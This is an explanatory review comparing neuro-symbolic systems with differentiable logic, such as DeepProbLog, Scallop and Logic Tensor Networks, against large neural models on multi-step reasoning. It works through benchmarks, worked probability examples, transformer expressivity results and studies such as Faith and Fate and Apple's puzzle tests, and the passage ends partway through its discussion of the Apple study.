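# Do neuro-symbolic systems with differentiable logic overcome the reasoning limits of large neural models?

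## What is being combined, and which reasoning limits are in dispute

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes on examples. Networks cope well with messy inputs such as photographs and ordinary prose, but people can't simply read the reason for a given output from those numbers. In a rule system, people write knowledge as if-then statements, a program derives what follows, and anyone can check the steps. But the program can't use a photograph until it has been converted into symbols. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), which argues for combining the two approaches, describes the field as a family of frameworks, and these differ considerably.

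Large neural models have made the case for combining neural networks with logic harder to judge, because they answer many reasoning questions without a logic component. These models are networks trained on very broad data, such as language models, which produce text, and vision-language models, which also take images as input. Advocates of neuro-symbolic AI reply that these answers are unreliable in specific ways, and that a component that applies rules explicitly would help. Evaluating that claim requires knowing which failures the advocates mean and where in the system the logic would go.

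### One story, from text to answer

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a test of reasoning about families, gives a story roughly like this. Frank visits the park with his father, Brett. Frank then phones his brother Boyd, hoping to go for a beer, but Boyd takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The question is how Brett and Jim are related.

In the text, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother, and Jim is Boyd's son. Each of these is a hop, meaning one stated relation in the chain that links the two people in the question. The chain runs from Brett to Frank to Boyd to Jim, so the question has three hops, and the details about beer and baseball don't affect the answer.

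Getting to the answer takes rules, which are if-then statements that turn two relations into one. If Frank is Brett's son and Boyd is Frank's brother, then Boyd is Brett's son. If Boyd is Brett's son and Jim is Boyd's son, then Jim is Brett's grandson. That last fact appears nowhere in the story. Every application of a rule shortens the chain by one, so a question with *k* hops needs *k* − 1 applications. (In a real family Boyd might be a half-brother with a different father. Sinha and colleagues simplify kinship on purpose, so that each rule always holds.)

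A neuro-symbolic system splits this work between a perception network and a reasoner. The perception network takes the text and assigns probabilities to concepts, the named intermediate symbols that the logic works on, such as "Boyd is Frank's brother". The reasoner then applies rules to the concepts to derive the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the perception network assigns the three facts probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. If the facts are independent and no other reading of the sentences leads to the same answer, a probabilistic reasoner gives "grandson" a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84. The rules add no uncertainty, so all of it comes from reading the text.

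### Three places to put the logic

The systems at issue here include the logic during training. Two well-known examples are the programming languages *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which extends an existing probabilistic logic language, and the later *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023), which is based on rules of the kind database systems use. A programmer writes rules, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother, and a neural network supplies facts with probabilities attached. The reasoner is differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with those probabilities, so errors in the final answer can train the network. Terminology varies between groups. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls the network a concept extractor and the reasoner an inference layer.

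The simplest alternative is a large neural model alone. It reads the story and writes an answer, often after writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. One of those steps may well be "Boyd is Brett's son", but no separate program stores the rule behind that step or checks that the step follows. Whatever the model has learned about families is spread across its adjustable parameters.

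The other rival approach keeps the general model and gives it a solver, a conventional program that derives or checks conclusions exactly. Belle and Marcus cite Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question into logical formulas and a symbolic program computes the solution. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, builds a version with three stages. A language model writes premises in plain English, a second model translates them into code, and a solver called Clingo works out what the code implies. The conclusion must be true if the premises and the code are accurate, but if the code misstates a premise, Clingo will reason just as exactly from the misstatement. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, are also solvers in this sense. These solvers are not differentiable,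 so an error in the answer gives no smooth signal that could pass back through the solver to correct the model.

Chen divides the field into "integrative" approaches, where symbolic reasoning happens within the neural network, and "hybrid" approaches, where a separate symbolic solver does the reasoning. Whether differentiable logic overcomes the limits of large models is mostly a question about integrative approaches. A model that calls a solver is clearly hybrid.

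The division between hybrid and integrative systems is not clean. Chen classes DeepProbLog as integrative, yet Manhaeve and colleagues say its neural and logical sides are black boxes to each other, which seems to describe two separate parts. Chen also classes as hybrid a 2023 system that joins a language model to differentiable symbolic programming. The system Chen builds to represent the integrative approach differs from both. It is a network in which each neuron learns to act as one of sixteen logic gates, such as AND or OR, and no perception network supplies named concepts. Conclusions about that network may not apply to DeepProbLog or Scallop. It seems safer to ask whether errors in a given system's answer can propagate back through its logic and change what the network has learned.

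The label "neuro-symbolic" causes similar confusion. Belle and Marcus apply it broadly enough to cover language models that call a code interpreter, and they count Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as neuro-symbolic successes. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, and AlphaProof searches for proofs that Lean verifies. Both may be good evidence for combining networks with symbols in general, but they are not evidence for differentiable logic, because in both the exact reasoning happens in a separate program.

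### Four claims about large neural models

Belle and Marcus list six weaknesses of purely neural systems. Two of them, the need for large amounts of data and the difficulty of adding expert knowledge, mainly concern what it takes to build a system. The rest, and Chen's complaint about written reasoning, amount to four testable claims.

The simplest disputed limit is that accuracy falls as inference chains lengthen. Experimenters can test this by adding steps while keeping the rules and the style of the text fixed. Some decline would be unremarkable, because a system that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten steps right only about 82% of the time. Even a perfect reasoner would decline if it got its facts from a fallible perception network, since longer chains need more facts to be correct. The more serious version of the claim is that large models get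 worse at *composing* relations as chains grow, even when they have extracted every stated fact correctly.

Critics also claim that neural models lack systematic generalisation, the ability to apply familiar rules correctly in combinations, or at lengths, that training did not contain. A fair test shows the model every rule during training and holds back only some of the combinations. The dispute predates deep learning. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and inferred that thoughts are built from parts that can be rearranged. They argued that the neural networks of their day had no such structured parts, and so could at best implement a symbolic mind. Belle and Marcus cite experiments from 2018 as evidence of the modern form of this weakness, but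 those experiments tested recurrent networks, an older and much smaller kind of model, and the limits have changed since then.

Another complaint is that neural models violate constraints. An ordinary network spreads probability over possible outputs, and nothing excludes those that break a rule. Marconato and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop whenever the camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network trained on past driving may usually output "stop" in those cases, but nothing forbids "go". The test is to count violations, preferably on inputs unlike the training data. Adding logic does not automatically remove the problem. Some neuro-symbolic systems use the rules only as a penalty during training, and Marconato and colleagues point out that the outputs of such systems can still break the rules. Other systems apply the rules at prediction time, but only to the concepts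 the network has detected, so a pedestrian the network misses will not trigger the rule.

The last claim is that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Chen distinguishes this from a different fault, in which the conclusion does not follow from the written premises. A careful reader can spot that fault, but reading alone cannot settle whether the premises played any part in producing the conclusion, because an argument can read the same whether or not the model used it. One way to test this is to alter a written step and see whether the answer changes. When a reasoner or solver derives the answer, that derivation is the actual computation, so the doubt is instead about how the system got the concepts or formulas from the input.

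### The tasks that researchers use to test them

Much of the evidence comes from a few artificial tasks, which are useful because the experimenter generates the questions and so knows exactly which facts and rules each answer requires.

CLUTRR, the source of the story about Frank and Boyd, covers 22 family relations, such as mother and brother-in-law. A program generates a random family tree that obeys a fixed set of composition rules. It picks two relatives to ask about and works backwards to find a chain of facts that implies how they are related. It then turns the facts into prose using 6,016 passages written by paid online workers. Each passage covers one to three facts, and the program joins passages together for longer stories. Names change from story to story, so memorising a family doesn't help. In the main experiment, Sinha and colleagues train on stories of two and three hops, or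 two to four, and test on stories of two to ten. They keep a tenth of the rule combinations and a fifth of the worker-written passages out of training. They can also add facts that are true of the family but useless for answering the question.

In its original form, CLUTRR requires a system to extract the relations from the text and learn the kinship rules from examples. Many later studies change this task. *PBEBench* (2025), which is mainly about a different benchmark, also runs language models on CLUTRR with a fixed prompt and no training on the stories, but these models have presumably seen kinship terms many times in ordinary text. Some neuro-symbolic systems receive the rules from a programmer. Chen objects that such systems need a full list of rules for each new subject, which is easy enough for families but infeasible for hundreds of broad topics. CLUTRR scores can therefore come from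 systems that learned the rules from the stories, were given them, or absorbed them elsewhere, so they do not all measure quite the same ability.

MNIST-addition, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced, is much smaller. The input is two images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and the label is their sum. For example, images of a 3 and a 5 come with the label 8, which nine different ordered pairs of digits could produce. The programmer supplies the rule for addition, and the perception network has to learn to recognise digits from the sums alone. This is label supervision, which means training only on final answers, with no correct values given for the concepts (here, the digits). Manhaeve and colleagues compare their system with an ordinary network that takes both images together and chooses among the 19 possible sums. They also set a harder version with multi-digit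 numbers. The arithmetic is trivial, but researchers keep using the task because it isolates the question of what a network learns about concepts when the only feedback concerns the answer.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) tests reasoning about pictures. It has 100,000 generated images of simple scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. It also has about a million questions, each paired with a small program that computes the answer from a complete description of the scene. One question asks for the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal object that is itself to the left of a big sphere. Its program finds the big sphere, selects the brown metal object to its left, then selects the cylinder to the left of that object and reports its size. The programs show which kinds of reasoning each question needs.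 Experimenters can also give a system the scene description instead of the image, to see which errors remain when it makes no mistakes of vision.

Johnson and colleagues also took care to remove easy clues, such as answers common enough to guess without looking at the image. But they warn that high accuracy on CLEVR is not a goal in itself, because a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of its small world might do well on it and then fail on real photographs. This warning applies especially to neuro-symbolic systems, whose designers often know the rules of the test world and write them in.

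## The case for putting differentiable logic inside the model

Advocates of differentiable logic want systems that learn from raw images and text but still apply known rules exactly. They expect the same rules to work on any new problem that uses the same concepts, and they expect answers never to break those rules. Training should need fewer labelled examples, because the network doesn't have to learn rules that a programmer has already written. A person who doubts an answer should also be able to trace it back through the rules to the concepts the network detected. Marconato and colleagues list similar benefits and argue that they make these systems an ideal choice for high-stakes uses. But they also warn that reusing and tracing concepts only works if the network has learned the intended meaning of each concept, which correct answers don't guarantee.

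### The argument against relying on scale

Belle and Marcus make the general case that purely neural models have limits that may be beyond repair. They reject the idea that "scaling is all you need", meaning that networks will reach general intelligence if developers keep enlarging them and training them on more data. Logical reasoning depends on being able to swap one symbol for another. If Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Cal, then Ann is older than Cal, and the same holds for any other three names. Belle and Marcus suggest that a language model may do well on problems like those in its training data but struggle when a problem is new or slightly altered. They conclude that a logical solver distinct from the language model is unavoidable.

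Their evidence seems too weak for that conclusion. It includes a 2022 study of planning and two 2025 studies, from Apple and Salesforce, in which language models struggled to carry out procedures precisely and to complete tasks over several turns. Models have improved a great deal since these studies, and the failures of the particular models tested can't show that later ones will fail too.

Even if Belle and Marcus are right, a solver distinct from the language model could be a separate program that the model calls. The narrower case for differentiable logic is that it helps teach the perception network its concepts. Paying people to label every concept in every image is expensive, and final answers are often cheaper to collect. With a differentiable reasoner, the system's errors on those answers can train the network directly.

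Belle and Marcus don't claim that adding logic is enough. They call neuro-symbolic AI probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

### Adding up the ways to reach an answer

When Manhaeve and colleagues built DeepProbLog, they started from the logic instead of the network, and they kept the inference method of the language it extends almost unchanged. That method finds every assignment of concepts from which the rules derive the answer, then adds up the probabilities of those assignments:

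P(answer | input) = Σ P(assignment | input), over all assignments that entail the answer

In MNIST-addition, the digit-sum task, an assignment is a pair of digits. Suppose the perception network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 4 and 0.3 of being a 9. For the second image, it gives 0.8 to a 5 and 0.2 to a 0. That leaves four possible readings:

| First image | Second image | Sum | Probability |
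|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 9 | 5 | 14 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

Two of the readings give a sum of 9, so P(sum = 9) = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

The program for this task has two lines, one connecting each image to the network's ten possible digits and the other defining the sum. DeepProbLog first keeps only the parts of the program relevant to the question, so for a sum of 1 it ignores every digit above 1. It then rewrites what remains as a logical formula, compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and runs that circuit on the network's probabilities.

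The compilation step matters because different routes to an answer can overlap, and adding their probabilities then counts some outcomes more than once. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a player flips two coins and draws a ball, and wins if at least one coin lands heads or the ball is red. Suppose the coins land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and the ball is red with probability 0.5. Adding these gives 1.6, which is impossible for a probability. The correct figure is one minus the probability that all three fail, or 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. Compilation avoids the double counting and often makes the sum much shorter, although the number of assignments can still grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

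The same circuit supplies the training signal. In the digit example, the probability of a sum of 9 is

P(9) = p₄q₅ + p₉q₀

where p₄ and p₉ are the first image's probabilities of being a 4 or a 9, and q₅ and q₀ are the second image's probabilities of being a 5 or a 0. The gradient shows how fast P(9) changes as each of these numbers changes. For p₄ the slope is q₅, or 0.8, and for p₉ it is q₀, or 0.2. So if the training label is "9", raising p₄ helps four times as much as raising p₉. The two must still add up to 1, so any increase in one comes out of the other. Moving 0.1 from "9" to "4" raises P(9) by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06, from 0.62 to 0.68. Training therefore pushes the first image towards 4, although nobody has labelled it as a 4. By the same calculation it pushes the second image towards 5.

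The update can also be understood as a move towards the reading that best explains the label. Given that the sum is 9, the reading "4 and 5" has a probability of 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. The training step moves the network's 0.7 for "4" towards that 0.90. Backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back through a network, then calculates how to adjust the network's internal numbers. But if the network had started with a much higher probability for "9 and 0", the same calculation would have pushed it further towards those wrong digits.

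Li and colleagues designed Scallop partly to avoid the computation the exact sum requires. It offers several ways to combine probabilities, and they can give different results for the same question. The default keeps only the *k* most probable derivations of an answer. In the digit example with *k* = 1, it keeps "4 and 5", drops "9 and 0" and gives a probability of 0.56. A cruder option treats "and" as the smaller of two values and "or" as the larger. It gives 0.7, and only the first image's "4" receives a training signal. Scallop can also multiply and add, capping the total at 1. This gives the exact 0.62 here but overcounts when derivations overlap, as they do in the coin game.

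Li and colleagues recommend the default, usually with *k* = 3, but each option did best on some of their tasks (the smaller-or-larger option did best on CLEVR, for example). Scallop applies its rules exactly, but the probabilities it attaches to the results are often approximations. The approximations don't seem to have done much harm on these tasks.

### Replacing true and false with degrees of truth

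Another design starts from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, proposed it, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, set it out in full. Every statement gets a truth value between 0 and 1. A neural network supplies the values of basic statements, such as "this image shows a 4", and arithmetic replaces the logical words:

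- not *a* = 1 − *a*
- *a* and *b* = *ab*
- *a* or *b* = *a* + *b* − *ab*
- if *a* then *b* = 1 − *a* + *ab*

Training adjusts the network to make the whole collection of rules as true as possible. Labels are also statements in that collection, so a developer who knows only that an image shows an 8 or a 9 can add that as a statement.

To score a rule about every item in a dataset, a system must combine many truth values. Badreddine and colleagues use a kind of average that can give extra weight to exceptions. With the exponent *p* set to 2, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 combine to about 0.59, while the plain average is 0.70. One exception lowers the score without making the rule false, which suits rules of thumb.

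These truth values look like probabilities but combine differently. In the digit example, multiplication gives "4 and 5" a value of 0.56 and "9 and 0" a value of 0.06, as before. The fuzzy "or" then gives 0.56 + 0.06 − 0.56 × 0.06, or about 0.59, whereas the probability was 0.62. The formula subtracts the product to account for both readings being true, which is impossible because no image is both a 4 and a 9.

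A more basic defect appears when a statement occurs twice. "A and A" means the same as "A", so if A has a value of 0.9, the combination should too, but the product gives 0.81. Probabilistic reasoning avoids this error because repeating a statement doesn't make it less likely. The defect matters in practice because programmers can write the same rule in several ways, and Marconato and colleagues point out that a fuzzy translation may turn these equivalent versions into different training objectives. They add that for some problems, the highest fuzzy score may not even correspond to a true-or-false solution of the original rules.

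Designers can choose a different formula for "and", such as max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which always gives 0 when a statement is combined with its negation. But this formula often gives the network no training signal. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, the result is 0, and it stays 0 if *a* rises to 0.45. The gradient is zero whenever *a* + *b* is below 1, which covers half of all possible pairs. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, proved that when this formula combines *n* statements, only 1/*n*! of the possible inputs give any signal. For five statements, that is one in 120. An untrained digit network that gives each digit a value of about 0.1 would start well inside the region with no signal.

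Taking the smaller of the two values solves both problems, since "A and A" then equals "A" and some gradient always remains. But the whole training signal goes to the lowest value. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a raven painted red and the rule that all ravens are black. If the network correctly recognises the red raven, this operator directs the entire training signal at correcting that one exception.

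The product is usually the best compromise. *logLTN* (2023), a paper on a variant of the design, cites the finding by van Krieken and colleagues that it is the most suitable choice. But the product has trouble with long rules. The slope for each statement is the product of all the other values, so with ten statements at 0.5, each slope is only about 0.002. Taking logarithms avoids this by turning the product into a sum. But mixing logarithms with ordinary truth values fails for some formulas, such as "either everything is P or everything is Q", and *logLTN* tries to fix that. Badreddine and colleagues deal with a related problem, vanishing or exploding gradients at the extremes, by moving truth values slightly away from exact 0 or 1. As a result, "*a* and true" no longer exactly equals *a*.

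Researchers still use the design. Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, extended it to rules about order in time, such as the rule that a completed handwritten digit in a video is still complete in the next frame. They also review earlier work on interpreting images and report that adding logical knowledge during training consistently beat learning from data alone. Those earlier studies mostly used rules to constrain which objects and relations can appear together, so they support using logic to aid perception more than using it to carry out long inferences.

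### Using rules as a penalty or running them backwards

The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same sum as DeepProbLog but only during training. In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, the neural part outputs both the concepts and the answer. The penalty added to the usual training objective is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all concept assignments that fit the rules and the label. For the digit example with the label "9", the penalty is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. It would be 0 if the network put all its probability on pairs that sum to 9, and it grows as more probability goes to other pairs.

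Belle and Marcus observe that the semantic loss and DeepProbLog do essentially similar work when they compute gradients. They differ after training, when developers who used the semantic loss can discard the rules and run the network alone. This saves memory and makes answering fast, but nothing then prevents the network from reading two digits as 4 and 5 and giving their sum as 8.

Abductive learning, a method that Marconato and colleagues trace to Zhou (2019), works backwards from the correct answer. Abduction means inferring facts that would explain an observation. Suppose the network classifies the two images as 4 and 6, but the label gives their sum as 9. The system searches for digits that sum to 9 and are as close as possible to the network's prediction. It then trains the network on those digits as if a person had supplied them. Both "4 and 5" and "3 and 6" change one digit by one,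 so the choice between them depends on how the designer measures closeness.

The reasoner in abductive learning doesn't have to be differentiable. It gives the network ordinary labels, so a conventional solver can do the search without softened rules. This weakens the narrower case for differentiable logic, because a system can learn concepts from final answers without passing a gradient through the rules. One disadvantage is that abductive learning commits to one explanation at each step, whereas DeepProbLog would divide its signal between "4 and 5" and "9 and 0" according to their probabilities. Marconato and colleagues report that abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks both tend to get stuck more easily in solutions that small adjustments can't improve.

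### Which designs guarantee that answers obey the rules

The designs differ most in what the rules do once training is over. Marconato and colleagues compare them on this point:

| Design | What the rules do when the system answers | Do answers always obey the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog and related probabilistic systems | Derive the answer from the concepts | Yes |
| Abductive learning | Derive the answer from the concepts | Yes |
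| Logic Tensor Networks | Score each possible answer against the most likely concepts | Usually |
| Semantic loss | Nothing | No |

In a probabilistic system, an answer that contradicts the rules has a probability of exactly zero. Training with the semantic loss achieves this only if the penalty falls to exactly zero, and even then the network may break the rules on new inputs.

Logic Tensor Networks can fail when the predicted concepts conflict. For example, a rule may forbid a traffic light from showing red and green together, while the network gives each colour a probability above one half. The system takes the most likely value of each concept before it looks for an answer, so every answer it can give breaks the rule. Marconato and colleagues mention a 2024 system, CCN+, that adds a fuzzy-logic layer to the network's output so that every answer complies.

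None of these guarantees helps when the network misreads or misses a concept, like the pedestrian in the driving example. The benefit is usually called "validity", which can easily imply a broader guarantee than the designs provide.

### The results that made the case

The best early evidence that logic reduces the need for labelled data comes from MNIST-addition. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the system, compares it with an ordinary neural network. The table gives average accuracy on test images.

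| Labelled pairs in training | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

DeepProbLog's advantage over the ordinary network grows as data becomes scarce, because its network only has to tell ten digits apart, while the ordinary network has to learn the right response to 100 combinations of digits. But with 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's results varied by about 25 percentage points either way, so a user with that little data couldn't rely on getting the average result.

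The experiments also support the claim about reuse. The network trained on single-digit sums scored 93.4% on sums of two-digit numbers without further training. A DeepProbLog model trained directly on 15,000 two-digit examples scored 95.2%, which was not significantly different. The ordinary network scored 60.9% with the same 15,000 examples and about 1% with 1,500.

These comparisons favor DeepProbLog because the programmer gave it the definition of addition, while the ordinary network had to learn addition from examples. The results show that building in existing knowledge saves data, but not that DeepProbLog reasons better than a network that has already learned to add. The gap also depended on the ordinary network's design. In their original 2018 experiments, Manhaeve and colleagues also tried a network that processed each image separately with shared layers. It learned faster and was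 more accurate than the network that took both images together, though it still did worse than DeepProbLog.

Sorting is a more impressive example of reuse. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a standard sorting procedure in which a network had to learn only whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy. An earlier system called differentiable Forth, which also fills gaps in a written program, matched this when trained on lists of two or three numbers but scored only 21% when trained on lists of four. On arithmetic word problems, both systems scored about 96%.

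NS-VQA (Yi and colleagues, 2018) and the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (Mao and colleagues, 2019) became standard points of comparison on CLEVR, a test that asks questions about pictures of simple coloured shapes. Both turn a question into a small program and run it on a description of the objects that a network finds in the picture. NS-VQA runs the program as ordinary code, so its success is evidence for separating vision from reasoning, but not for making the reasoning differentiable. The Concept Learner makes the steps differentiable, so it can learn from questions and answers what words such as "red" and "cube" refer to. Li and colleagues later reported that Scallop performed comparably to both, with a 51-line program and no design specific to CLEVR.

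Scallop's largest reported gain came from a maze game. The system sees an image of a five-by-five grid and must guide a character to a goal without touching an enemy. Scallop reached a success rate of 99.4% after 50 training games, while a standard neural network for learning games reached 84.9% after 50,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their program contained the rules of the game, which the network didn't have and couldn't easily have used. Those rules probably account for most of the thousandfold reduction in training games.

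In another task, a system has to decide whether a dashed curve connects two dots in an image. Adding a four-line logic program to an image-recognition network raised accuracy by about 4% over the same kind of network alone. This improvement is much smaller than the one in the maze, but it may be more informative because the comparison uses the same kind of network with and without the rules.

Li and colleagues also tested how well Scallop learns from less data, using photographs of handwritten formulas labelled only with their results. Accuracy fell from 97.9% with all the training data to 93.0% with a quarter of it. A neuro-symbolic method designed for this task fell similarly, from 98.5% to 93.3%, but another neuro-symbolic method fell from 71.7% to 5.1%. So combining a network with symbols isn't enough by itself to make a system learn well from less data. A lot also depends on how the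 training signal gets from the answer back to the network.

The best example of traceability is Li and colleagues' analysis of Scallop's errors. On CLUTRR, the test of family relationships, they reported a 25% improvement over rival models, including a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that they had trained further on the task. They then checked the facts that the perception network passed to the reasoner and found that the network had extracted only 84.7% of the family relations correctly. Across their tasks, most errors came from perception, not the rules. Developers can act on that finding, for example by training a better perception network, and it would have been much harder to get from a single network that outputs only an answer.

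GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its score is weak evidence about today's large neural models. MNIST-addition is even more dated as a test. A current vision-language model can read two clear handwritten digits and add them without training on the task or a rule from a programmer. DeepProbLog's network was tiny by comparison, with about 44,000 parameters, and it learned to read digits from a few thousand sums. But a developer who can start from a large model doesn't need to teach it digits. The argument from scarce data now seems strongest for concepts that large models haven't already learned, such as the readings of an unusual scientific instrument.

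Some builders of differentiable reasoners have responded by using large models as the perception network. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of Scallop that can use twelve large models, including language and vision models, to extract facts and assign probabilities to them. The rules then derive answers from those facts. This gives the reasoner far richer concepts than a small digit network could. But if the large model is used without further training, gradients through the logic don't improve its concepts, and a conventional solver could replace the differentiable reasoner.

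## The case that large neural models reason without a logic component

The main rival view is that large neural models need no logic component because they can learn to reason from training. Its supporters mostly accept that the failures critics report were real, but they blame particular models, many now obsolete, and the practice of making models answer without first working through the problem. They think developers can fix both problems by training better models to write long chains of thought, without writing explicit rules for tasks such as identifying grandparents or adding numbers.

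Part of the case concerns what networks can compute in principle, and theorists have proved a good deal about that. Whether training produces networks that reason is a separate question that only experiments can settle.

### What a model gains by writing out its steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates every token's vector, a list of numbers, using the vectors of other tokens. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of updating before it produces its next token, whether the question has two hops or two hundred. Each round builds on the previous one, and a longer question adds work to each round without increasing the number of rounds.

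This limits what a transformer can do in one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if it may grow wider for longer inputs and if each gate can test whether enough of its inputs are on. TC⁰ includes some substantial problems, such as multiplying long numbers. But it probably excludes many problems in which each step depends on the one before, such as tracking five cups through a long series of swaps. ("Probably" because this rests on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but haven't proved.)

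A chain of thought loosens the limit because the model reads its own output. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, the next pass has only one swap to apply. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that how much this adds depends on the number of steps. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result, a polynomial number of steps (at most some fixed power of the input's length) lets a transformer solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

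In these proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine by using the tokens it writes as memory. A Turing machine has an internal state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes tokens that record the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. On the next pass, it adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, looks up the latest symbol written there, and works out the next step.

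So some setting of a transformer's weights will carry out any such procedure, which means the architecture doesn't rule out multi-step inference. But in these proofs a mathematician chooses the weights. Training has to find them from examples, and it may produce different weights that give the right answers on those examples and wrong ones elsewhere. The theorems don't establish how likely that is.

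### When a model could learn a procedure and doesn't

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of this gap. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 solved only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training included every step of the working. As Dziri and colleagues point out, transformers can express solutions to all three tasks, so the failure was one of learning.

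The models may have been matching fragments of problems they had seen. The partial calculations needed for a problem had appeared in training more often when a model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. In one set of multiplications larger than those in training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written working. This evidence is correlational, but a model that was following the procedure would be unlikely to show these patterns.

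Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors must pile up in long chains. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and let *c* be the largest chance that a chain that has gone wrong returns to the correct value at the next step. Then the probability *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps satisfies

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

As the chain grows, this upper limit approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, long chains succeed at most about 9% of the time. Raising the chance of recovery to 9% raises the limit to 90%. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is much rarer than error, which seems reasonable for a model that writes each step once and moves on, but much less so for one that checks its work and goes back. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether training can teach a model to notice and repair its own mistakes.

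### Training on answers that a program can check

Dziri and colleagues trained their models by imitation, making them more likely to produce the next token of a given text. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model try problems and rewards it for success. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing openly how much reinforcement learning helps when a program can check the answers. R1 matched o1, an earlier OpenAI model that also wrote long chains of thought.

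In a simplified example of this training, a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and two of them end in the right answer. A checking program gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives the successes a score of +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the two successful solutions more likely and those in the other six less likely. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a poor approach, become more common without anyone having to demonstrate them.

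Reinforcement learning, like the differentiable reasoners in DeepProbLog and Scallop, learns from final answers alone. A differentiable reasoner can compute which concept to adjust and by how much, but reinforcement learning may give every token in a chain the same credit, even tokens in a faulty step if the final answer was still right. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore probably needs many more attempts. But it needs no list of concepts and no rules for deriving answers, and the developer can discard the checker after training.

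It is less clear whether this training teaches new reasoning or makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. In 2025, Yue and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, and found that models without the extra training caught up with models that had it. Shojaee and colleagues found a similar result on an established set of mathematics problems when both kinds of model could write the same total amount of text. But models with the extra training did better on newer competition problems and on puzzles of medium difficulty. The competition result is hard to interpret because older problems may have leaked into the training data, so the puzzles are better evidence that the training adds something.

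### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The same Apple study is better known for the failures it reports, and Belle and Marcus use it as evidence that neural models have lasting limits. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

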